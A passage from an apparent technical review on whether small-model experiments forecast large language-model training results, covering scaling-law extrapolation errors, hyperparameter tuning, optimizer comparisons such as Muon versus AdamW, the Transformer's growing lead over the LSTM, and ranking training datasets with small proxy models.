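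With all the runs and the better methods, the law's typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character. At four or five characters per token, that is roughly 0.014 nats per token, less than the variation Kaplan and colleagues saw between random seeds. This is a very good forecast for models trained with 64 times as much compute as the largest in the fit. Under the 2020 compute law, though, an error of 0.014 nats at a loss of 3 is as large as the effect of changing compute by about 10 per cent.

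By Lourie and colleagues' arithmetic for the compute used in small runs, a search of this kind, with 256 combinations at each of the four model sizes used for fitting, takes only about a third as much compute as one run at 1 billion parameters, before counting the extra steps for learning rate decay.

The number of runs required depends on how many settings really matter. Near the best combination, the loss rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Lourie and colleagues call the number of steep directions the effective number of hyperparameters, $\gamma$. If one ignores random variation between runs, the expected gap between the best of $M$ random combinations and the true optimum shrinks as

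$$\text{gap} \propto M^{-2/\gamma}$$

A team that needs 100 runs to get within a given distance of the optimum when $\gamma$ is 2 would need about 14 runs when $\gamma$ is 1 and about 860 when $\gamma$ is 3. In the experiments, $\gamma$ fell towards 1 as the models grew.

### Do larger models need less tuning?

Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. At those rates, four random tries on the larger model have about a 73 per cent chance of at least one such result, the same as 16 tries on the smaller one. These results suggest searching widely on small models, where runs take less compute, and then adjusting the settings only slightly as models grow.

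Wortsman and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite, that larger models are more sensitive to the learning rate, even with qk-layernorm. They measured sensitivity as how much worse a model does, on average, when the learning rate varies between 0.0003 and 0.3 instead of taking its best value.

The two studies asked different questions. Wortsman and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of data, about 13 billion tokens, and included very high learning rates, at which large models fail first. Lourie and colleagues increased the data with model size and counted how many combinations of settings did well. A large model could have many good settings and still fail more severely than a small one at bad settings.

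Some of the small models' difficulty probably came from the search range. Lourie and colleagues used the same range of batch sizes for every model, from about 65,000 to 4.2 million tokens. Their 4-million-parameter models trained on 134 million tokens, so a run with the largest batch size took 32 steps before the final decay. A seventh of the combinations used that batch size. At 134 million parameters, the same batch size allowed 1,024 steps. Porian and colleagues had found that a 5-million-parameter model did best with batches of about 40,000 tokens, below this range. A team that adapts its search range to each model size might therefore need far fewer than 256 combinations.

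The definition of a good combination also allows a generous margin of 0.1 bits per character, or roughly 0.3 nats per token, which is many times the effect of a typical intervention. On a large model, getting within 0.02 nats of the best loss may be hard even if getting within 0.3 is easy. Lourie and colleagues tried several formulas for how the best settings change with scale, and none worked consistently.

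### How small errors grow

Even well-tuned small models give slightly inaccurate losses, and extrapolation magnifies the inaccuracy. In the simplest case, the irreducible loss is known and the scaling law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The prediction for a larger model is then a weighted sum of the measurements. With $K$ sizes, and $u$ standing for the logarithm of size, the weight on measurement $j$ is

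$$h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_* - \bar u)(u_j - \bar u)}{\sum_k (u_k - \bar u)^2}$$

where $u_*$ is the target and $\bar u$ is the average of the sizes tested. Measurements at the ends of the range have the largest weights, and the weights grow with the distance to the target.

A line fitted to models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters can be extended to predict the loss at 34 billion. If the measured loss above the irreducible level is 1 per cent too high at 34 million, the prediction is 3.7 per cent too high. If it is instead 1 per cent too high at 4 million, the line becomes steeper and the prediction is 3.2 per cent too low. Poor tuning of the smallest models can therefore make a recipe look better at large scale than it is, so a comparison can unfairly favour the option whose smallest models are tuned worse.

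In practice, the irreducible loss is unknown too, and the fit has to estimate it from models whose losses are nowhere near it. Here are two invented laws, with $N$ measured in multiples of 4 million parameters:

$$L_1 = 1.5 + 2.5\,N^{-0.2} \qquad L_2 = 2.0 + 2.0\,N^{-0.266}$$

Between 4 and 34 million parameters, they differ by at most about 0.014 nats, so ordinary noise could hide the difference. At 34 billion parameters, they differ by 0.27 nats.

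Lourie and colleagues saw the same thing in real data. They repeatedly fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four sizes. The curves agreed well near the data but spread apart farther from it, and the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. All the curves described a single recipe, so a developer who mistook two of them for different recipes would have wrongly concluded that one was clearly better.

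### Pre-norm against post-norm

Lourie and colleagues' test case was where to put the normalization steps in a Transformer, a question whose answer is now well known. These steps rescale the lists of numbers that pass between layers. The original 2017 design, post-norm, normalizes after adding a layer's output to its input. Pre-norm normalizes only the copy of the input that goes into the layer, leaving the main path alone. The field needed about three years and a theoretical analysis to settle on pre-norm, whose advantage is greatest in deep models.

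The team used models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, fitting laws to the two smaller sizes and checking them on the largest. For pre-norm, they tried 128 random combinations of settings at each size. For post-norm, which was harder to tune, they tried about 512 at each of the smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. Pre-norm had lower losses over the range they tested, and its share of good settings rose faster as models grew.

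The forecast for larger models depended on whether the pre-norm and post-norm scaling laws were fitted with the same irreducible loss. When each architecture had its own, the fitted curves crossed beyond the tested sizes and post-norm eventually won. With a shared irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead and its advantage grew with compute. Both versions predicted the held-out models' losses about equally well, so those results did not show which forecast to trust.

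In theory, two recipes tested on the same text have the same irreducible loss, but tuning errors also affect the constant fitted to estimate it, as happened in the runs without a rule for training length. The post-norm models with 134 million parameters may also have needed more than 128 tuning trials. If so, their losses were too high, and the comparison was biased against them.

Lourie and colleagues concluded in favour of pre-norm, partly because an architecture that is hard to tune is worse in practice even if it could be better in theory. That is sensible advice for a developer with a limited budget, but it doesn't establish which architecture has the lower loss when both are fully tuned. Knowing the answer in advance also helped them. A team facing a new question would have had two contradictory forecasts and no past results to help choose between them, although the measurements within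 the tested range would still have favoured pre-norm.

### Why other researchers trust small models less

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed published scaling laws and found many hard to reproduce. According to Lourie and colleagues, they also found that laws built on models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Reflection AI likewise got little signal from models with fewer than half a billion active parameters. Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning for such results. Their own experiments make that explanation plausible, but they did not retune the models behind the laws that had failed.

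Choshen and colleagues tested scaling laws on models that developers had released or described. They collected the losses of 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 laws to predict the loss of the largest model in a family from smaller ones. The best typical error was about 4 per cent of the loss. They considered this good enough because random restarts can change the loss by up to 3.5 per cent, and because they found no widely adopted change with a reported benefit below 4 per cent.

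That standard is too loose for the decisions developers face now. With the 2020 compute exponent, reducing loss by 4 per cent takes more than twice the compute. A scaling law with a typical error of 4 per cent can help set the budget for a training run, but it is of little use for choosing between two good optimizers.

The fitted constants also differed greatly between families, including the exponents for model size and data. Choshen and colleagues could still sometimes predict loss well by borrowing the part of the law that depends on model size from another family. For OLMo, a family of open models, they predicted the loss at 7 billion parameters to within 1 per cent using only checkpoints from a 1-billion-parameter model. The same method failed badly for Meta's OPT family, where predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37 per cent when they started from 8.7 billion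 parameters and by 15 per cent when they started from 30 billion.

Choshen and colleagues' advice on choosing runs overlaps with that of Lourie and colleagues more than the difference in tone suggests. Other things being equal, models close to the target in size predict it best, but a single anomalous run can spoil a fit, so several small models are sometimes more useful than one large one. Choshen and colleagues also recommend using checkpoints from the middle of training, after discarding roughly the first tenth of each run. This saves compute when an error of several per cent is acceptable. For finer comparisons, it is probably better to branch off from each checkpoint and decay the learning rate before measuring the loss, because Lourie and colleagues got a large improvement from decay.

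### Designing the comparison

For the team choosing between Adam and a new optimizer, the most important step is to tune each one separately at every model size. The same learning rate can produce different step sizes in the two optimizers, so using one rate for both is not a fair test. Unequal tuning is also central to the dispute over how much new optimizers gain, and it can affect even a comparison of two datasets. Giving each option the same number of trials is a reasonable start, but it is not enough if one is harder to tune. The team should keep searching until further trials no longer lower either option's loss enough to change the decision.

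A few well-separated sizes are better than many similar ones, because measurements near the middle of the range have little influence on the slope. A useful check needs at least three sizes, two to fit a line and a larger one to test it. The largest should stay out of the fit until the team has written down its prediction. For a comparison, the team has to train both options at the largest size and check the predicted gap between them as well as the two losses.

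Lourie and colleagues also derived how to divide a tuning budget among model sizes, but they have not yet tested the plan in an experiment. Their example has four sizes, each taking four times as much compute to train as the one below. The smallest gets the most runs, but the largest gets the most compute, about three times as much as the next size down. Errors at the largest sizes harm the prediction most, while better tuning at the smallest sizes takes very little compute.

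The team should then base its decision mainly on the gap between the optimizers at the largest sizes it has tested, and on whether that gap is growing or shrinking. If the new optimizer saves 20 per cent of compute at 34 million parameters and 12 per cent at 134 million, the next step is to repeat both measurements with new seeds and add a larger pair of models. Extending the two fitted curves to the target size would be quicker, but most of the predicted gap could come from the estimates of irreducible loss, however precise the prediction looked.

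## Do gains from new optimizers and architectures hold as models grow?

When a new optimizer's gain shrinks from one small model to the next larger one, the optimizer may be losing its advantage as models grow, or its settings may suit the smaller model better. Researchers have been arguing since 2025 about which explanation fits Muon, an optimizer that some leading developers have already adopted. In the best-studied comparison of architectures, by contrast, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM seems to have grown with compute.

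### How AdamW, Muon and SOAP work

AdamW is the form of Adam that most developers use. For each parameter $w$ it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient. Leaving out some small corrections, it then takes the step

$$\Delta w = -\eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} + \lambda w\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ evens out the steps, so a parameter with tiny gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

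AdamW treats every parameter separately, although most of them belong to matrices, the grids of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. Muon works on a whole matrix at once. It averages the gradients into a matrix $M$ and splits this into three parts:

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

Here $U$ and $V$ describe a set of directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly $M$ acts along each direction. Muon drops $\Sigma$ and changes the weights by $-\eta\,UV^{\top}$. If the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1, a step along $M$ would change the weights a hundred times as much in the first direction as in the third, whereas Muon changes them equally in all three. Computing the decomposition exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^{\top}$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Developers usually keep Adam for the embeddings.

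SOAP stays closer to Adam. As Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) explain in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, it tracks how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together and rotates the gradient into coordinates where they are nearly uncorrelated. It then applies Adam's rule in those coordinates and rotates the result back. SOAP needs much more memory than AdamW, while Muon needs less.

### An advantage that shrank

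Inventors of new optimizers have often reported that theirs train a model twice as fast as AdamW. To check such claims, Wen, Hall and colleagues tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025, revised October 2026). They trained Llama-type models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

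Many of the earlier claims relied on a weak baseline. Several teams had compared their optimizer with AdamW at the learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, on a model of about 100 million parameters. Tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

Wen and colleagues therefore tuned every optimizer separately. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, until no change did. They did this at six combinations of model size and amount of data, worked out which settings needed to change with scale, and retuned those settings at six more. They measured each optimizer's speedup over AdamW as a compute-equivalent gain, counted in tokens, and ignored the extra arithmetic in each step because a good implementation keeps it below 10 per cent.

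No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. Those that treat each parameter separately, as AdamW does, averaged less than 1.2 times as fast. Optimizers that work on whole matrices, including Muon and SOAP, were about 1.3 times as fast for models of up to 520 million parameters. But their speedup fell from as much as 1.4 times for the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Separate scaling laws fitted to AdamW and Muon predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

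For a given small model, however, the speedup from matrix-based optimizers rose with the number of tokens per parameter. Muon performed best at one to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP overtook it at eight times. Rankings could also reverse during training as the learning rate fell, so comparing optimizers partway through could lead to the wrong choice.

The evidence is weakest for the 1.2-billion-parameter models, which matter most here. Running a full search at that size for every optimizer would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings from smaller models. They checked the method with a full search for AdamW at the lowest data ratio, and the extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 nats of the best. This is reassuring for AdamW, but the method could have worked less well for Muon.

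### An advantage that held

In December 2025, Qiu, Chen and colleagues replied in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the gains probably shrank because of how researchers choose settings for larger models. Slightly poor settings can eliminate Muon's entire gain, because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

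Muon and AdamW also need different rules. Under µP, AdamW's learning rate for the layers' matrices falls in proportion to width. Muon already fixes the overall strength of each update, so its learning rate should stay the same as long as a matrix keeps its proportions. Qiu and colleagues also found that the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the weights at each step, $\eta\lambda$, should fall in proportion to width for every optimizer they tested. With AdamW this happens by itself, because $\eta$ falls. With Muon the developer has to lower $\lambda$. A developer who leaves $\lambda$ alone gets roughly the right decay with AdamW and increasingly too much with Muon. (Kosson and colleagues had favoured keeping $\eta\lambda$ constant. Qiu's wider models also trained on more data, which may explain the difference.)

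To test these rules, the team tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a model with 190 million parameters, then used the rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion. Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of about 130,000 tokens. Muon, SOAP and SOAP's predecessor Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. When the team left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they applied AdamW's scaling rule to Muon, it was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

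AdamW was well tuned in this comparison too. Halving or doubling the larger models' learning rate or weight decay never improved the result for any of the four optimizers.

The two studies differ in ways that make it hard to say exactly what went wrong in the first, but their treatment of Muon's weight decay stands out. Wen and colleagues concluded that AdamW has four hyperparameters that need retuning with scale, including weight decay, while Muon has only its learning rate. If Qiu and colleagues are right, Muon's weight decay needed to change too. Wen and colleagues had some evidence for keeping it fixed, since a single value came within 0.0064 nats of the best result in all six of their initial experimental setups, but the largest models in those setups had only about 500 million parameters.

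### How much of the shrinkage comes from tuning?

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, some of the same researchers (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) returned to the 1.2-billion-parameter models and tested Hyperball, a replacement for weight decay that resets each weight matrix to its original overall size after every step. Muon with ordinary weight decay again gained about 10 per cent over AdamW. With Hyperball it gained 20 to 30 per cent, and the gain grew with longer training. So Muon's gain did not have to drop to 10 per cent at this model size.

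Hyperball can also help Adam, so not all of the recovered gain is due to Muon. On a public benchmark that counts training steps to a fixed loss, Hyperball cut Adam's count from 5,625 to 4,875 and left Muon's at 3,325. Adam needed 1.69 times as many steps as Muon when both used weight decay, and 1.47 times as many when both used Hyperball. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) argues that the method works by making the effective learning rate larger early in training, and reproduces its behaviour by changing only Muon's learning rate schedule. If that is right, the Muon runs without Hyperball may just have had a poor schedule.

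Tests on larger models still favour Muon. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared it with AdamW on models of 100 million to 4 billion parameters and found that Muon needed 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens to reach the same loss, a gain of 1.11 to 1.18 in the units of the other studies. To reach a loss of 3.2 nats, AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon whether the model had 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters. Essential AI searched for settings mainly at 100 million parameters, checked them at 500 million, ran a smaller search at 1 billion and used the results for the two largest sizes. It also rescaled Muon's updates to match the typical size of AdamW's, a rule that Qiu and colleagues consider wrong when models get wider. The true gain at 4 billion parameters could therefore be higher.

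Beyond that size, there is more evidence about which optimizer is better than about how much better it is. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 nats lower than one trained with AdamW, though the researchers chose both sets of hyperparameters by hand. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models of up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token.

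The prediction that Muon would fall behind once models reached 7 billion parameters now looks wrong, and there was a statistical reason to doubt it from the start. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained more than 250 models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted a separate Chinchilla-type law for each of five optimizers. Leaving out a single run could change the fitted constants greatly. AdamW's coefficient on model size, for example, was 4,966 ± 4,612. In these fits AdamW had larger exponents than Muon but also a higher irreducible loss, so any ranking extrapolated to larger models would have depended on poorly known constants.

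The team's remedy was to give all optimizers AdamW's exponents and irreducible loss, and let each one multiply the effective model size and the effective amount of data by its own constants:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}}$$

This law, fitted to models below 1 billion parameters, predicted the losses at 1.5 billion with less than half the error of the separate fits. Muon's $\rho_N$ was close to 1, and its $\rho_D$ was 1.41 on Llama-type models and 2.08 on a second family with a different architecture and dataset. Using Muon was therefore like training on more data rather than training a larger model.

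The shared law assumes that each optimizer's data efficiency is the same at every size, so it can't settle whether the gains decline as models grow. Its success at 1.5 billion parameters does make a steep decline less likely. But the gap between 1.41 and 2.08 is larger than the decline in dispute, so a developer who measured Muon's gain on one architecture and dataset could not safely assume the same gain on another.

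| Study | Model sizes | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | up to 1.4, falling to about 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 throughout |
| Essential AI | 100 million to 4 billion | 1.11 to 1.18 |
| Volkova and colleagues | 50 million to 1.5 billion | 1.41 or 2.08, depending on the model family |

In an earlier study, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that Muon matched AdamW with 52 per cent of the compute, according to *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). That is a gain in compute efficiency of about 1.9 times, higher than most of the results above.

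Tuning probably explains most of the fall from 1.4 to 1.1, since Qiu's team produced a fall of that size by changing only the scaling rules. The decline also didn't continue at the same rate. A power law through 1.4 at 130 million parameters and 1.1 at 1.2 billion would reach 1.0, meaning no gain, at about 3 billion, but Muon was still ahead at 4 billion and above. A slower decline remains possible. Ruling it out would require a thorough search for the best settings of both optimizers at two large, well-separated sizes, and developers use small models to avoid the expense of such searches.

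Scale does cause one problem for Muon that better learning rates cannot fix. Muon's quick approximation works badly on singular values that are very small relative to the rest of the matrix. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) finds that these values shrink as models grow from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most layers they fall roughly as model size to the power −0.25, so a model 1,000 times larger would have values about 6 times smaller. In some late layers the power is as steep as −0.96, which would make them about 760 times smaller. At the size of the largest current models, the usual approximation would fail in those layers unless the developer added rounds of multiplication or adjusted the coefficients. DeepSeek-V4, a very large model, already uses a more accurate version.

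### Batch size can change the winner

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, kept the model and the data (about 1.7 billion tokens) fixed and retuned five optimizers at each of several batch sizes. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, leading by up to 0.012 nats. With batches of 2 million tokens it came third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo. At a loss of about 3.3, that gap is equivalent to roughly 13 per cent of compute under the 2020 law. Replacing weight decay with Hyperball also changed the best optimizer from SOAP to Shampoo.

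A simple model can explain why the best optimizer depends on batch size. In this model, the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, and the gradient contains random noise. A sophisticated optimizer takes larger steps in the flat directions to make faster progress, but this also amplifies the noise. With a fixed number of tokens, small batches mean many noisy steps, so the amplified noise does the most damage. Large batches mean fewer, more accurate steps, so faster progress matters more. Dang and colleagues proved that plain gradient descent can do better than the more sophisticated Newton's method with small batches and worse with large ones, even when both use the best possible learning rate and momentum.

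Batch size may also explain another disagreement. In a 2025 benchmark, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi ranked two refinements of Adam above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the benchmark's small batches. Its most carefully tuned runs used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The refinements average out noise, which helps most when batches are small.

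Batch size makes it hard to test optimizers on small proxy models. Large training runs use large batches to keep thousands of processors busy. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA tested batches of up to 100 million tokens and found that AdamW got worse at such sizes, while Muon and SOAP continued to perform well. At that batch size, a small run on 1.7 billion tokens would last only 17 steps, so a proxy can't match the large run's batch size and still have a sensible number of steps. The NVIDIA team also found that the standard version of SOAP became unstable with large batches because its rotation lagged behind the current gradients. They removed the spikes in the loss by recomputing the rotation at every step and using a better estimate of how the gradients vary.

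Essential AI found that Muon's advantage over AdamW stayed constant or grew as batch size increased, up to 16 million tokens. Tests with small batches are therefore more likely to understate Muon's value than to overstate it. Choosing among Muon, SOAP and Shampoo is harder, because their losses are close and their ranking changes.

### Architectures that failed to transfer or changed rank

Gains from new architectures have also been hard to reproduce. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt many published modifications of the Transformer in a single codebase. Most brought no meaningful improvement, and most of those that did help were either minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. The models compared were similar in size, so the gains disappeared after a change of codebase rather than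 an increase in scale. The team suspected that many gains depend on details of implementation.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained ten architectures, from the standard Transformer to designs that replace attention altogether, at different sizes. They found that the best architecture could change with scale, so a developer who chose the best one among small models would sometimes have chosen the wrong one for a large model.

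### The Transformer and the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues give the clearest measurement of a gain that grows. They trained LSTMs and two kinds of Transformer on the same web text. One was a modern Transformer. The other had its activation function, normalization, method of encoding word positions and learning rate schedule set back to roughly their 2017 versions. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law, $L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$, to the best results at each amount of compute:

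| Architecture | $A$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. The fitted exponents imply that this ratio grows as the LSTM's compute to the power $1 - 0.067/0.093 = 0.28$, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in that compute.

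The two Transformers had almost the same exponent, and so did Transformers trained with AdamW and with plain gradient descent. The team concluded that most changes to the Transformer since 2017 bring constant gains. That conclusion is reasonable for the range they tested, but the evidence for each change is weaker, because they scaled the four changes only as a bundle. If one gain grew and another shrank, their combined gain could still look constant. The small difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 would raise the gain by about 10 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute, and by about 80 per cent over a millionfold increase.

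They also measured changes one at a time, on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters:

- Moving the normalization step from after each layer to before it gave a gain of 1.87.
- AdamW instead of plain gradient descent gave 1.67.
- Rotary position encoding, a newer way of telling the model where each token stands, gave 1.44.
- SwiGLU, a newer activation function, gave 1.17.
- The learning rate schedule made less than 5 per cent difference.

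Such gains do not simply multiply, which is why the total gain over the LSTM was a factor of 7.9 and not the predicted 21.7. Almost all of the shortfall comes from the four changes that separate the two Transformers, which together should have given a factor of 3.55 but gave only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a complete Model T because its other parts were designed for a different engine, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are. Likewise, removing one component from a modern Transformer may hurt performance more than adding it originally helped.

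But the size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from the fitted curves. When the team compared individual training runs instead, the four changes together gave a gain of 2.7, much closer to the expected 3.55, and the total gain over the LSTM was 5.9. The gains seem likely to overlap, but a developer cannot determine from these experiments how much to discount them.

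### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this figure by combining the gains from individual innovations.

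The changes tested at small scale gave a combined 7.9-fold gain. Estimates from other studies added a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, about 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better tokenizers, which divide text into the units a model processes. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

They then extended the fitted curves to $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with a Transformer whose size follows the 2020 rule gives a gain of 352. Switching to the Chinchilla rule gives a further gain of 3.7, assuming developers had actually been following the old rule. The constant gains, including mixture-of-experts, give 2.6. The product is about 3,360, roughly a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000. Including the estimates for data and tokenizers, which the team left out as too uncertain, would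 raise it to about 16,000.

According to this analysis, 88 per cent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. Much of the apparent progress since 2012 came from using the Transformer at ever larger scale, and people training small models gained far less.

The main weakness is how far the estimate extrapolates. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and, at 40 tokens per parameter, took roughly $2\times10^{17}$ operations to train. The 2023 figure is about 65,000 times higher. The team varied the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by a quarter in each direction, a change of only 0.0065. With the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations held fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical error on the exponents was at most 0.001, much smaller than the change tested, but it leaves out any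 error from poor tuning.

The estimated gap between LSTMs and Transformers could be too large or too small. The LSTMs had only one layer, which worked better than two at the sizes tested but might not at a scale thousands of times larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost no time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, all the models read sequences of only 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens in a long context, so the short sequences probably hid part of the Transformer's advantage.

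The first part of the extrapolation is supported by Sanderson and colleagues (2025), who estimated the Transformer's gain over the LSTM at 20 to 50 at around $10^{19}$ operations, where the fitted curves imply roughly 50. But the extrapolation continues for another factor of more than 1,000 in compute, and nobody is likely to train an LSTM at that scale to check it. The target of 22,000 is uncertain too. Whitfill (2025) argues that a bias in the historical data may have inflated it about tenfold, in which case the reconstruction would overshoot. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM very likely grew with compute, but the figure of 352 could easily be several times too high or too low.

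### Two opposite errors

A team that relies on small models can adopt a change whose gain later fades, or discard one whose gain would have grown. The first error usually does limited damage. If the gain falls to nothing, the team has wasted some engineering work, and it loses compute only if the change becomes harmful. The team can also detect the error by training one of its larger models without the change.

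The second error is harder to discover because nobody trains the larger model that would reveal it. Suppose a change has a gain of 0.9 in a small test, meaning that the old recipe could match it with 10 per cent less compute. If the gain grew as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, the change would break even before compute doubled and have a gain of about 3.3 at a hundred times the compute. A rule that accepts only changes that help at every size tested would reject it.

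Such rules may still be sensible, because growth that fast seems to be rare. Among the architectural changes that Gundlach's team tested, only the move from the LSTM to the Transformer clearly showed it. One precaution that takes little extra compute is to record how each gain changes with model size, and to test one larger pair of models whenever a rejected change was catching up with the baseline. If each measured gain is accurate to about 5 per cent, two measurements a hundredfold apart in compute give the exponent of the gain's growth to within about 0.015. That is precise enough to easily detect growth like the Transformer's, at 0.28, but a drift of 0.04, like the one between the old and new Transformers, would be hard to tell from the effect of slightly uneven tuning.

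## Do small models pick the right training data?

A team can choose between two datasets much as it would choose between two optimizers, by training a small model on each and comparing the results. Choosing data this way is harder, but researchers have tested the method more directly for data, by also training the larger models that a developer would normally skip.

### Why data is harder to test than an optimizer

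New training data changes what there is to learn, and with it the scaling law, whereas a new optimizer changes how a model learns from a given text. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), every dataset has its own slope and irreducible loss, so the curves for two datasets can easily cross between small and large scales.

Loss also becomes a less neutral measure, because a dataset that resembles the test text has an advantage. A team that tests on Wikipedia will tend to favour encyclopedic data, whether or not it makes a more useful model. Data researchers therefore often compare benchmark scores too, which can disagree with loss. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Saada and colleagues that filtering text with a quality classifier may raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss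 on high-quality text.

A dataset's effect also depends on the other training settings. The best learning rate differs from one dataset to another, and a long run can use up a good dataset when a short test uses only a small part of it.

### Ranking 25 datasets

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. Some datasets were well-known collections such as C4, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, and others were variants with different sources, quality filters or deduplication rules. They trained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter and scored it by its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

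The 25 datasets make 300 pairs. For each pair, the team checked whether the small models put the two datasets in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did. The share of pairs in the same order is the decision accuracy:

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order at both sizes}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Guessing would give a decision accuracy of 50 per cent. Models with 150 million parameters got about 80 per cent, or 240 of the 300 pairs, and by the usual formula each used about 2 per cent of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter target model. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, recalculated the accuracies from the released scores and found that none of the 13 smaller sizes exceeded 89 per cent, not even the 530-million-parameter models, which used almost a quarter of the target's compute.

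Some of the remaining errors are probably due to noise. The average scores of the 25 datasets at 1 billion parameters spanned only 7.6 percentage points, so neighbours in the ranking were about 0.3 points apart on average. On a single test, the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same large model was up to 2 points. Averaging over ten tests and three random seeds reduces this variation, but no method could reliably order nearly tied datasets.

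How well small models rank training data depends heavily on the test. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave useful rankings with 100,000 times less compute than the target, while HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, needed far more. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave rankings little better than chance until the models were as large as the target. Small models often ranked the data more accurately when the researchers used the probability the models gave to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. On several tests, this raised decision accuracy above 80 per cent with 0.01 per cent of the target's compute, about what a 10-million-parameter model used. These included two sets of programming problems that were too hard for the small models to solve. The change did not help on two sets of mathematics problems.

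In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well models with 4 to 90 million parameters predicted each next token in expert-written solutions. The best of their measures ranked the 25 datasets as accurately as ordinary test scores did with roughly 10,000 times more compute.

*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a separate set of models. The ranking of the conventional web datasets stayed broadly stable from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters. But Mixture Vitae, a dataset with a lot of instruction-like and reasoning material, rose from near the bottom at the smallest size to the middle at the largest, so a team that tested only at 130 million parameters would have rejected it.

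### Does the ranking need a scaling law?

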